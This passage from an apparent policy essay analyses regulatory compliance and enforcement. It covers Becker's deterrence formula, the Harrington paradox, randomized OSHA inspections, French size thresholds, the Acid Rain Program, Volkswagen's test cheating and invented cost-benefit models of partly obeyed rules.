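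Part of the theory comes from John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better in any single round by taking advantage of the other, but both are worse off if both do it. Scholz showed that tit-for-tat is likely to produce cooperation under conditions he thought were common in regulation. Under this strategy, the agency cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes it when it does, and forgives it once it complies again.

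Suppose compliance costs a firm $2 million a year when the agency is cooperative. A firm that cheats pays nothing in the first year, because the agency still trusts it. The agency then starts punishing the firm, and continued cheating costs it $4 million a year in fines and legal fees. After three years the cheating firm has paid $8 million, while a firm that complied throughout has paid $6 million.

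Careful firms benefit because they can talk through a problem with the inspector without facing an immediate penalty. The agency also saves money. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. They don't assume that firms divide neatly into good and bad, since the same executive may want both to obey the law and to maximise profit, and can act on either motive on a given day. Braithwaite, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), attributes the theory's influence to how it reconciles evidence that punishment and persuasion each work in some cases and backfire in others.

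The strategy works only if the agency notices cheating and will deal with the firm again. A firm that is about to close, or that sees an inspector once a decade, has little reason to worry about next year's penalty. The agency also has to let each firm that cheats get away with it once. That may be acceptable if the result is a dirty restaurant kitchen, but not if it is a collapsed dam.

Another danger of friendly relations is that officials start to serve the firms they are supposed to regulate. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that cooperation risks capture and corruption, and they propose giving citizen groups a formal role in regulation to guard against both.

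Responsive regulation also changes how officials enforce a rule, but not what the rule requires. A careful firm still has to fill in the forms unless officials can waive them. If they can, they have to judge which firms deserve a waiver, and they will make the kind of mistakes Schauer had in mind.

### "Reasonable care"

Lawmakers can also write the requirement itself more loosely. Schauer compares a police officer who may ticket anyone driving over 55mph with one told only to "ensure safe driving". Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the looser instruction a standard. An officer applying the standard can ignore a safe driver doing 60mph on an empty road and stop a dangerous one doing 50mph in fog.

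A legal standard that requires firms to take "reasonable care" costs careful firms little at first, because they already take care and can choose their own methods.

The drawback of requiring "reasonable care" is that a firm can't be sure an inspector or a court will agree with its judgment. Careful firms are likely to worry about this most. They may buy precautions they don't need, or pay lawyers to document the ones they have, while a careless firm assumes it is already doing enough. Inspectors will also find it harder to prove that a firm failed to take reasonable care than that it left the guard off a machine.

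Some agencies try a compromise called a performance standard, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. For example, an employer might have to keep dust below a certain level but could use fans, filters or a different process. OSHA often promoted its rules as performance standards that would give employers flexibility, but Breger (2024) found that these promises were often forgotten once enforcement began. Many of the standards also failed to meet Congress's requirement that performance criteria be objective.

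Firms that dislike the uncertainty of a loose standard can ask the agency to explain exactly what it expects. But inspectors may then treat the explanation as a checklist, and the standard can gradually become the kind of detailed rule it was supposed to replace.

### Exempting small firms

Governments often exempt small firms from a rule entirely. They usually measure size by number of employees, though AI laws use computing power, spending or revenue. An exemption makes sense where much of the cost of compliance is the same for every firm, as with the 40 hours of legal work.

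Exempting small firms from a safety rule can leave out some of the firms for which the case for the rule is strongest. A workshop with five employees may store enough solvent to burn down the street, and small firms are more likely to be unable to pay damages for the harm they cause.

A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many legal duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then share profits with its staff and set up a health and safety committee and a works council, which represents employees. It also faces greater liability for workplace accidents and higher costs if it dismisses ten or more workers at once.

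Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and then dropped sharply. According to NCPA's *Impact of ObamaCare on Business*, a blog post about the study, firms with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by more than two to one.

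The economists used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would produce a bulge below it and a gap above it. A cost for every worker would also make all larger firms smaller than they would otherwise be. They found both effects and calculated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages couldn't fall enough to offset the extra cost, so unemployment rose. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

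In their model, workers lose the most and small firms gain, because wages are lower and small firms don't have the duties. So the exemption relieves small firms of a burden and also helps them at other people's expense. But the estimate covers the whole package of duties and doesn't show what the health and safety committee costs or how many accidents it prevents.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, questioned whether the firms just below the threshold were as small as they reported. The earlier study's main figures came from employers' tax returns. When Askenazy and colleagues recounted employees using payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold.

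Under-reporting seems to have worked. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the number of employees they declared went above 49, but hardly changed when the actual number passed 50. Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't, which suggests that many avoided the duties without limiting their growth.

This weakens the claim that the threshold kept firms small, but doesn't settle the matter. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data, in which the jump at 50 was less clear, and got similar cost estimates. They explained that their result depended mainly on the shift among larger firms, not the spike. Askenazy and colleagues reply that such studies assume firms above the threshold obey the law, when many don't.

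The 50-employee threshold is unfair to honest firms. A company that reports all 52 of its employees has to take on the duties, while a less honest competitor of the same size can avoid them by underreporting. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the government use its existing payroll records to check which firms are above the threshold. That would help the honest company, but a firm determined to avoid the duties might then stop hiring at 49.

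## Whether enforcement changes careless behaviour

French firms that declared 49 employees when they had more were betting that nobody would check the payroll records. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the standard account of such bets. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. A firm that cares only about its average costs will therefore comply when

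s < p × F

Here s is what the firm would save by breaking the rule, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a machine guard costs a workshop $5,000 a year in slower production, and the fine for leaving it off is $40,000. The workshop will fit the guard if its chance of a fine is above 12.5% a year, which requires inspections more than once every eight years. Real inspections are much rarer. Matthew Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, reports that OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces subject to OSHA's rules. If the chance of a fine is 1% a year, the workshop's fines average $400 a year, and it saves $4,600 a year by leaving the guard off. An agency that couldn't afford more inspectors would have to raise the fine above $500,000 to make fitting the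 guard cheaper.

Raising fines costs less than hiring inspectors, but it doesn't further deter a judgment-proof firm. Becker also mentions a common view among people with experience of the courts that the chance of punishment deters offenders more than its severity does. The simple formula doesn't predict this, because in it doubling p has the same effect as doubling F.

Becker thought the law should permit some offenses because catching offenders costs money, and he asked how many. He also thought that offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. If so, whether an actor is persuadable or an evader depends on its chance of being fined. The workshop is an evader when that chance is 1% but becomes persuadable at 15%.

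### Harrington's puzzle

By Becker's formula, many American firms should ignore expensive rules, yet many seem to obey them. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who published a model of it in 1988. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory Dealing*, state the paradox as three facts about the EPA: the agency rarely pursues the violators it finds, the penalties violators can expect are small compared with the cost of complying, and firms still comply much of the time.

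Harrington proposed that an agency can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms according to their records. In his model, firms move between two groups that differ in how often the agency inspects them and how heavily it fines them.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm $100,000 a year. The agency inspects firms in a trusted group once every five years on average. It doesn't fine the violators it finds, but moves them to a watch list. It inspects firms on the watch list once every two years on average, fines violators $150,000, and returns a firm to the trusted group once it passes an inspection. A firm that keeps violating the rule while on the watch list pays an average of $75,000 a year in fines, less than the cost of complying, so Becker's formula implies that the firm will never comply.

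But a firm that never complies will stay on the watch list and pay $75,000 a year indefinitely. A firm does better if it complies while it is on the list, which takes two years on average, and then breaks the rule for about five years until an inspector catches it again. This strategy costs $200,000 every seven years, or a little under $29,000 a year. The firm therefore complies for two years in seven, even though the fines alone would never make that worthwhile. It never pays a fine, so the agency's records would make enforcement look useless.

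Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage*, tested the model in a laboratory where participants moved between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the economists could explain by assuming that people don't calculate perfectly.

Heyes and Rickman suggest instead that the agency makes deals, tolerating violations in some places to get better compliance in others. For example, it might be lenient with a company's remote plant if the company cleans up the one next to a town.

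Fines play a smaller role in other explanations. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics emphasise social norms and corporate culture. Managers who comply because they think they should are careful actors, and their compliance owes little to fines. Gray and Scholz found in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* that firms reacted to OSHA penalties with a delay, and that the chance of a penalty affected accidents differently from its size. They concluded that firms don't simply compare expected penalties with costs. A fine may work partly by drawing managers' attention to a hazard they had ignored.

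The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. If an agency overlooks trivial violations and prosecutes dangerous ones, its average penalty will be low, but firms will still have good reason to avoid the dangerous ones. And the claim that firms mostly comply may be wrong.

### Random inspections in California

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether inspections make workplaces safer. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so the places they inspect tend to be more dangerous. Injuries usually fall after an especially bad year even without an inspection, which can make a useless inspection look effective. Inspections can also look harmful, because they make firms record injuries more carefully. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, very large factories reported injury rates more than twice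 as high as before.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, all with a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, since an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives to record those.

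Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine testified to Congress in 2012 that the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no effect on employment, pay or sales, though their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

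Levine very roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. That assumes all the costs of injuries fell by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the savings would be about $83,000. Neither figure subtracts what the firms spent to become safer.

The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate", though Levine had compared the study to a clinical trial. The researchers didn't know which eligible firms had not been randomly selected, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit, and the comparison group may include a few they skipped. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the later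 difference.

Earlier research had been mixed. Levine lists three studies published between 1979 and 1991 that found no link between inspections and injuries, and several later ones that found one. None of them could use random selection.

All the firms in the California study had to follow the same rules, and any of them could be inspected. The results therefore measure the effect of an inspection on top of the effects of the rules and the threat of inspection. They also average over careful and careless firms. If half the injuries happened at firms that were already careful, and inspections changed nothing there, injuries at the careless firms must have fallen by about 19%.

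### Press releases about violators

Punishing one firm can also affect others. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. That spring, an inspector fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local newspaper ran the story on the same day as OSHA's press release.

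OSHA did not disclose the penalty cutoff, so firms couldn't adjust their behaviour to stay just below it. Johnson, who also worked on the California study, used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, except that OSHA was more likely to publicise them. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

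A press release reduced violations at these workplaces by 73% within five kilometers, and injuries fell too. The effect was about 36% within ten kilometers and 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). By comparison, the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), cites an estimate that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%.

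Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of at least 40, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain, but even matching 40 inspections is a large effect for a press release, which costs little.

The press releases led to improvement only where unions were strong. They made no difference where unions were weak and workers presumably had less power to protect themselves. Johnson attributes this to workers using bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers improving safety to avoid a confrontation. On this account, F in Becker's formula includes trouble with the workforce as well as the fine.

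Press releases can't replace inspections, because an inspector has to find the violations first. Fines seem to matter as well. Johnson cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, who found that EPA inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

### How many firms break the rules

Many violations can remain even after a large percentage fall. Cynthia Giles, the former EPA enforcement chief, asked colleagues to guess how many facilities seriously violate environmental rules, and they most often said 5% to 10%. That is close to the share of evaders in the popular version of Bowles's split. In *Next Generation Compliance*, Giles (2022) argues that the true figure is at least 25% for nearly every US program with data, and 50% to 70% for many of the programs that matter most for health.

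Her evidence comes from several kinds of measurement:

| Who | How measured | What counts | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemical makers producing small amounts of hazardous waste | 112 random inspections | Any violation of one set of rules | 34% |
| Ethylene oxide manufacturers | 67 random inspections | Any violation of one set of rules | 49% |
| Cities whose sewers also carry stormwater | 214 random inspections | Any violation of one set of rules | 61% |
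| About 7,000 large water polluters | Their own reports | Any violation during the year | 72–75% |
| The same water polluters | Their own reports | Significant violations during the year | 20–25% |
| The 25 largest coal power companies | Lawsuits | A lawsuit over one requirement | 72% |

Random inspections give the most representative figures, but these three samples are about twenty years old, and each covers one industry and one set of rules. They also include every violation, however minor. The EPA found random inspections too expensive to use widely.

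Nearly every large water polluter files compliance reports, and the share found in violation depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Roughly three-quarters of these facilities break some limit or reporting duty each year, but no more than a quarter have violations serious enough to be classed as "significant". Self-reporting also lets facilities hide problems. Ho and Honigsberg, in *Constructing Environmental Compliance*, mention an audit that found 12% of public water systems had misreported data.

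States can also make compliance look better than it is. In 2008, states that gave the EPA data on individual facilities had a serious violation rate of 60% among smaller water polluters, while states that sent only summaries claimed a rate of 18%. By 2015 the rate in the first group had fallen to 32%, after the EPA and a *New York Times* article drew attention to the problem.

Lawsuits are the weakest basis for estimating a violation rate, because they accumulate over many years and a company with a dozen plants counts as a violator even if only one plant broke the rule. Ordinary inspections can't establish the rate, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. If they choose 100 of a state's 1,000 facilities and find violations at 25, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%, depending on how many of the other 900 have violations.

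So Giles's 25% isn't an average for American environmental law, and she says that for many rules the EPA has no idea how many facilities comply. But even the water polluters' own reports show a rate of serious violations well above the 5% to 10% her colleagues guessed. If the same is true of other programs, Harrington's model has less of a paradox to explain.

Many firms install pollution controls and then run them badly or only part of the time, so a high violation rate doesn't mean that a quarter of firms are determined lawbreakers. Giles told the journalist David Roberts that a serious violator isn't breaking every rule every day. Often, she writes, a violation results from a series of poor choices, or from a failure to choose at all, rather than from a decision to break the rule. Becker's formula describes a decision, so it fits these firms poorly. A reminder or a simpler rule might reduce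 their violations more than a larger fine would.

### How the Acid Rain Program got firms to comply

Giles thinks the way a rule is written affects compliance more than anything inspectors do afterwards. Her best example is the EPA's Acid Rain Program, which began in the 1990s. Congress capped the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit and required each plant to have a tradable allowance for every ton. Giles credits compliance to other parts of the design rather than to the allowance market, which economists often praise.

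The Acid Rain Program required plants to measure their sulfur dioxide emissions continuously, so a plant couldn't hide high emissions by reducing them only for a test. Many other programs tested a plant's emissions only every few years.

A company might still be tempted to let its monitor break down when emissions were high, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines evidence of such strategic shutdowns. The Acid Rain Program dealt with this through automatic data substitution. Whenever a monitor failed or missed a quality check, the plant had to fill the gap with a high estimate, probably above its real emissions. The rules raised the estimate further as more data went missing.

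Suppose a plant emits 100 tons a day, allowances cost $200 a ton, and its monitor fails for ten days. If the rule makes the plant report 150 tons a day for those days, it needs 500 extra allowances, which cost $100,000. The company will want to fix the monitor quickly whether or not an inspector visits. Coglianese compares the rule to a parking garage's policy of charging a full day's fee to anyone who loses their ticket.

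Plants sent in their data electronically every quarter. Software flagged gaps and inconsistencies, and EPA staff could compare plants without leaving Washington. At the end of the year, each company's allowances had to match its emissions. A company that fell short automatically owed a penalty higher than the price of the missing allowances, so the EPA didn't have to build a case against it. The company was also allowed to emit less the following year. Reported compliance was over 99%, with very little enforcement.

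Becker's formula helps explain why this worked. When the chance of detection is close to 100%, a penalty of $201 a ton is enough to make a company buy a $200 allowance. If the chance were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $20,000 a ton. The Acid Rain Program still relied on deterrence, but it had automated most of the enforcement.

Giles contrasts it with New Source Review, a rule that covered many of the same power plants. Existing plants had to install modern pollution controls when they made major changes, but not when they did routine maintenance. Companies classified their own projects in private and tended to call even extensive rebuilding routine. Proving otherwise took long investigations, the lawsuits lasted two decades, and most of the companies the government caught paid less in fines than they had saved. The coal companies' 72% in the table is for this requirement.

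The comparison is persuasive because the same industry obeyed one rule and broke the other, so the kind of company involved can't explain the difference. But the rules differed in cost as well as design. Modern controls were expensive, while railway deregulation had made low-sulfur coal cheaper and the acid rain limits easier to meet. In Becker's terms, the companies had less to gain from cheating on the acid rain limits and were more likely to get caught.

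A similar program in California, called RECLAIM, did worse. It also used continuous monitoring, electronic reporting and tough substitution rules, but it covered a more varied set of polluters and had no automatic penalties. Its equipment malfunctioned early on, and the state ended up auditing every facility every year. It is also much easier to continuously monitor a power plant's chimney than leaking valves or the chemicals that rain washes off a farm.

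In a 2023 debate about Giles's book, the economist Jay Shimshack argued that better rule design works only alongside traditional enforcement and formal evaluation, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, *The Next Generation of Regulatory Compliance*. Giles also considers strong enforcement essential, though she thinks it can't make a badly designed rule work.

### Cheating on the test

When a rule depends on a measurement, firms have a reason to manipulate the measurement. In a talk on her research, Giles (2020) described how this happens with lead in American drinking water. A water system has to act if more than 10% of the homes it samples have too much lead. If 11 out of 100 homes do, the system can test ten more homes where it expects to find little lead. It then has 11 out of 110, exactly 10%, and doesn't have to act. Systems are supposed to sample homes with lead pipes, but a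 study in Georgia found that over half of the sampling sites didn't have them.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. The software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The EPA announced the violations in September 2015, after independent researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

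Volkswagen could pay for the harm it caused, and regulators knew where to find it. Ho and Honigsberg put the eventual cost to the company at over $30 billion. But even a penalty that large deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. If cheating had saved Volkswagen $3 billion, it would have been worthwhile at any chance of detection below about 10%. The software in its cars kept that chance low by recognising the official test.

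Until the discovery, the official results made Volkswagen look like a careful actor. Any compliance rate based on tests that firms can anticipate may also count evaders as compliant. The monitors in the Acid Rain Program were harder to evade in this way because they measured chimney emissions all year, with no separate test to recognise.

A better test could have caught Volkswagen much earlier. Ho and Honigsberg write that an engineer at an EPA laboratory built a prototype in the 1990s that could measure a car's emissions while it was being driven, but budget cuts closed the laboratory. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for financial fraud. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, and it received more than 12,000 tips in 2021. The engineers who write software to fool an official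 test usually know what it does, so a reward could make cheating riskier even where regulators' own tests fail.

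## How much a partly obeyed rule is worth

A safety rule is usually only partly obeyed, because some careless firms respond to inspections, fines and bad publicity and others don't. A short formula can show when such a rule is still worth its costs.

### Adding up the costs and benefits

Suppose a rule covers N firms. A share g of them are careful, a share m are persuadable and a share b are evaders. The rule's net benefit each year is

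N[m(rh − c − k) − gk] − E − D

The table explains the symbols and gives each one a value for an imaginary industry. All the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 100 |
| g | Share that are careful | 70% |
| m | Share that are persuadable | 20% |
| b | Share that are evaders | 10% |
| h | Harm each careless firm does per year without the rule | $10 million |
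| r | Part of that harm that compliance removes | 50% |
| c | Yearly cost of the precautions, per firm | $1 million |
| k | Yearly cost of the paperwork, per firm | $0.2 million |
| E | Yearly cost of enforcement | $10 million |
| D | Yearly harm from displacement | $0 |

A persuadable firm that complies prevents $5 million of harm a year. It spends $1 million on precautions and $0.2 million on paperwork, which leaves a gain of $3.8 million. The 20 persuadable firms together produce a gain of $76 million.

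For a careful firm, the rule adds only the cost of paperwork, since the firm's precautions and the harm they prevent are already in the baseline. The 70 careful firms spend $14 million a year on paperwork. This assumes that their existing precautions satisfy the rule. If each had to spend another $750,000 a year on a method no safer than its own, the rule would do more harm than good.

Evaders add nothing to either side, which is why b doesn't appear in the formula. They prevent no harm and pay no compliance costs. (An evader that pretends to comply, as Volkswagen did, does pay for the paperwork. If all ten did so here, it would cost another $2 million.)

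The net benefit is $52 million a year, which is the $76 million minus $14 million for the careful firms' paperwork and $10 million for enforcement. Displacement, which happens when business moves to firms that escape the rule, is zero in this example.

Careless firms did $300 million of harm a year before the rule and still do $200 million, and the evaders account for half of that. If the evaders complied too, the net benefit would rise to $90 million.

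### How few firms have to comply

If no careless firm obeyed this rule, it would lose $24 million a year, because the careful firms would still fill in their forms and the agency would still send inspectors. Each careless firm that does obey offsets $3.8 million of that loss, so six are slightly too few to break even and seven are enough. The rule is therefore worth having even if 23 of the 30 careless firms ignore it, which contradicts the claim that a rule is pointless because lawbreakers will break it.

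The compliance rate for the whole industry can be misleading, however, because most of the firms that comply in this example were careful already. When seven careless firms comply, an inspector who visited all 100 firms would find 77% of them obeying the rule, even though the rule barely covers its costs. At 90% compliance the rule gains $52 million, and at 75% it loses $5 million. The violation rates that Giles collected have the same limitation, since they don't show how many firms obeyed a rule because of it.

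Changing the other assumptions can also change the result. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the EPA calls the value at which a rule's net benefit changes sign a "switch point". The table gives the switch points for the invented industry when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Switch point |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per careless firm | $10 million | $4.8 million |
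| Part of the harm that compliance removes | 50% | 24% |
| Cost of precautions per firm | $1 million | $3.6 million |
| Cost of paperwork per firm | $0.2 million | $0.78 million |
| Cost of enforcement | $10 million | $62 million |
| Harm from displacement | $0 | $52 million |
| Share of careful firms (two-thirds of the rest are persuadable) | 70% | 89% |

The last row shows that a rule can fail because most firms in the industry are already careful. When 89 out of 100 firms would take care without the rule, only about seven change their behavior, and the benefit from those seven barely covers the cost of the inspectors and every firm's paperwork.

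Several smaller errors can add up to the same result. If the harm per firm is $7 million, precautions cost $1.5 million and paperwork costs $0.4 million, the rule loses $6 million a year, though none of these changes would cause a loss by itself. Switch points are still useful when an analyst can't estimate a number well, as often happens with the harm from a new technology. It may be easier to judge whether the harm exceeds $4.8 million than to estimate its size.

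The formula also assumes that evaders and persuadable firms are equally dangerous. If the total harm stays at $300 million but each evader does more of it than each persuadable firm, the rule breaks even when an evader does $20.4 million of harm and a persuadable firm does $4.8 million. Evaders would have to be more than four times as dangerous as persuadable firms before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

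### When one firm can cause a disaster for everyone

Adding up harm firm by firm makes sense for workplace injuries, though not for every kind of harm. If ten factories keep injuring their workers, the workers at the twenty factories that improved are still safer.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from goods that depend only on the smallest effort, which he called the weakest link. He imagined a low, circular island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are.

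In a pure weakest-link case, a single evader destroys a rule's whole benefit. The persuadable firms pay for precautions that protect nobody, and in the invented example the rule produces a net loss of $48 million a year.

Many shared disasters fall between the two cases, because a careless firm could cause one but in most years won't. Suppose each of n careless firms has a chance p of causing the same catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

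1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table compares 30 careless firms with 10, assuming the 20 persuadable firms become completely safe. Its last column shows how much damage the catastrophe would have to do to justify the rule's cost of $48 million a year.

| Yearly risk from each careless firm | Chance of catastrophe with 30 careless firms | Chance with 10 careless firms | Damage at which the rule breaks even |
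|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 10% | $290 million |
| 5% | 79% | 40% | $125 million |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 97% | $1.7 billion |

If each careless firm has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks, so a rule that makes 20 of the 30 firms safe cuts it by nearly two-thirds. If each firm's chance is 5%, the rule cuts the total risk by about half. At 30%, the ten firms that evade the rule are almost certain to cause the catastrophe by themselves, so persuading the other 20 to comply achieves very little.

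When each firm is this dangerous, most of the benefit comes from getting the last few careless firms to comply. Cutting their number from ten to one would reduce the chance from 97% to 30%. The agency should probably spend its money on finding evaders or cutting off their supplies, rather than on improving compliance among firms that already listen to it.

A partly obeyed rule can be worthwhile when one evader could cause a disaster, because a small reduction in risk is valuable if the disaster would be bad enough. Even in the last row, the rule pays for itself if the damage would exceed $1.7 billion.

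Time matters too, because ten firms running a risk for ten years are as dangerous as 100 firms running it for one. At 5% a year each, ten evaders have a 99.4% chance of causing the catastrophe within a decade. The rule raises the average wait from a little over one year to two and a half, but it doesn't prevent the catastrophe, so it is useful mainly if people use the extra time to find a better defense. If each firm's risk were 0.1% a year, the rule would lower the ten-year chance from 26% to about 10%, and most of that reduction would be lasting protection.

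These figures rest on an optimistic assumption about what compliance achieves. Suppose each firm's yearly risk is 5% and compliance only halves it, as it halves the harm in the main example. The rule would then lower the chance that at least one firm causes harm in a year from 79% to 64%. The risks may also not be independent, for example if every firm buys the same faulty valve.

### What official analysts assume

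Before a rule exists, analysts have to predict how many firms will obey it. In its 2024 guidelines, the EPA tells them to look at how the same industry has responded to related rules, or at similar firms if nobody has regulated the industry before. It says that in most cases they should analyse full compliance as well as other scenarios that the evidence supports, and discuss how much the compliance rate affects the result.

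A full-compliance scenario shows what the rule would do if everyone obeyed it, which makes different rules easier to compare, but it is often wrong as a forecast. In the invented industry, it would give a net benefit of $90 million instead of $52 million.

The EPA also warns that the reason for noncompliance can change the sign of the result, because firms may break a rule mainly where obeying it is expensive. Suppose precautions would cost each of the ten evaders in the invented industry $15 million a year instead of $1 million, and would still prevent only $5 million of harm. The three scenarios then give very different answers:

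| Who complies | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| All 30 careless firms | −$50 million |
| The 20 firms with low costs | $52 million |
| 20 firms chosen at random | −$41 million, on average |

An analyst who assumed full compliance would reject a rule that does good in practice. If firms complied at random, the analyst would at least be right about whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs. The result in the second row is uncomfortable, since the rule succeeds only because ten firms break it. A rule that exempted firms with very high costs would bring the same benefit without relying on lawbreaking, if the agency could identify those firms.

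Compliance with older rules also matters, because those rules are part of the baseline. The EPA gives the example of leaded petrol. The special pump nozzles worked less well than Giles's account suggests, and enough motorists still put leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded that the agency cites this as one reason for the later ban on lead in petrol. Analysts who assumed that everyone obeyed the earlier rule would have given the ban no credit for ending this practice.

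Assuming poor compliance in the baseline can cause the opposite error. Suppose a factory emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year. One rule limits it to 80 tons, a later rule limits it to 60, and the factory ignores both. If analysts measure each rule against the actual 100 tons and assume the factory will obey it, they credit the first rule with removing 20 tons and the second with removing 40. The total is 60 tons, although full obedience would have removed only 40 and the factory has removed none. The EPA therefore tells analysts to ask whether a new rule addresses the reason firms broke the old one.

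In December 2025, the EPA still said on its website that it would use the 2024 guidelines to evaluate its rules. Its analysts also continued to assume full compliance with existing rules. In May 2026, the EPA (2026) estimated that new requirements for 92 plants that burn hazardous waste would cost about $3,500 per plant in the first year, relative to a baseline in which every plant fully obeyed the current limits.

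On air pollution, though, the agency has departed from its guidelines in a more basic way: it has decided, as Feldscher reported, to stop putting a dollar value on health gains. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the decision abandons both those guidelines and decades of expert advice.

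Leaving out the value of the harm prevented would turn the $52 million gain in the invented example into a $48 million loss. Each persuadable firm that complied would add $1.2 million to that loss, so the rule would look better if more of the careless firms ignored it.

### The lead-paint rule

The EPA's guidelines cite the analysis of its 2008 lead paint rule as an example of one that assumed incomplete compliance. Renovating an old house can spread lead dust, which harms young children's mental development. The rule covers contractors who disturb lead paint in homes built before 1978 and in equally old buildings that young children regularly visit. They must become certified, train their workers, contain the dust and clean it up.

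The EPA assumed that contractors would follow the rule on 75% of the jobs it covered, and counted no costs for the other 25%. Its *Economic Analysis for the LRRP Opt-Out and Recordkeeping Proposed Rule* (2009), prepared for an amendment, explains that the 75% figure came from construction firms' compliance with OSHA's safety rules.

The EPA applied the same 75% to the benefits, according to *Review of Hotline Complaint Concerning Cost and Benefit Estimates* (2012), a report by its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The EPA estimated the 2008 rule's costs at $404 million a year and its benefits at $681 million to $1.7 billion. *Environmental Protection Agency*, a summary by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the net benefit as roughly $300 million to $1.3 billion a year.

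The compliance rate has little influence on whether this rule looks worthwhile, because it affects both costs and benefits. If contractors followed the rule on only half of jobs, costs would fall to about $270 million and the lower estimate of benefits to about $450 million. The harm also adds up across houses, since dust in one house doesn't cancel the protection of children in another.

Which contractors comply matters much more. To find out how many already worked safely, an EPA contractor approached a couple of hundred businesses and surveyed the first nine that agreed. The rule would affect 323,147 businesses. On average, more than 75% of the nine already used practices such as taping plastic sheeting to the floor, so the EPA concluded that the rule would require few changes and cost little.

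EPA officials told the inspector general that they could survey only nine businesses without special approval. Getting approval and doing the survey might have taken two years, and the agency had agreed in a legal settlement to issue the rule by March 2008. But nine volunteers can't represent an industry of that size. Businesses willing to discuss lead safety with a government contractor are probably more careful than most. If so, the EPA overestimated the share of careful businesses and underestimated both the rule's costs and its potential benefits.

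A worse possibility is that the contractors who obey the rule are mostly the ones who already worked safely. The EPA's two 75% figures are compatible with this. The rule would then prevent little harm and would mainly make those contractors pay for training and paperwork. The EPA expected training, certification and record-keeping under the amendment to cost $77 million a year, about a quarter of the $295 million total.

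Some contractors also pay for precautions on jobs where there is no lead. The test kits available in 2009 gave many false alarms. As a result, the EPA expected the amendment to require precautions on 5.4 million jobs in its first year, even though the kits would correctly identify lead paint on only 2.5 million of them. It assumed that better kits would reduce the 5.4 million to 3 million a year later.

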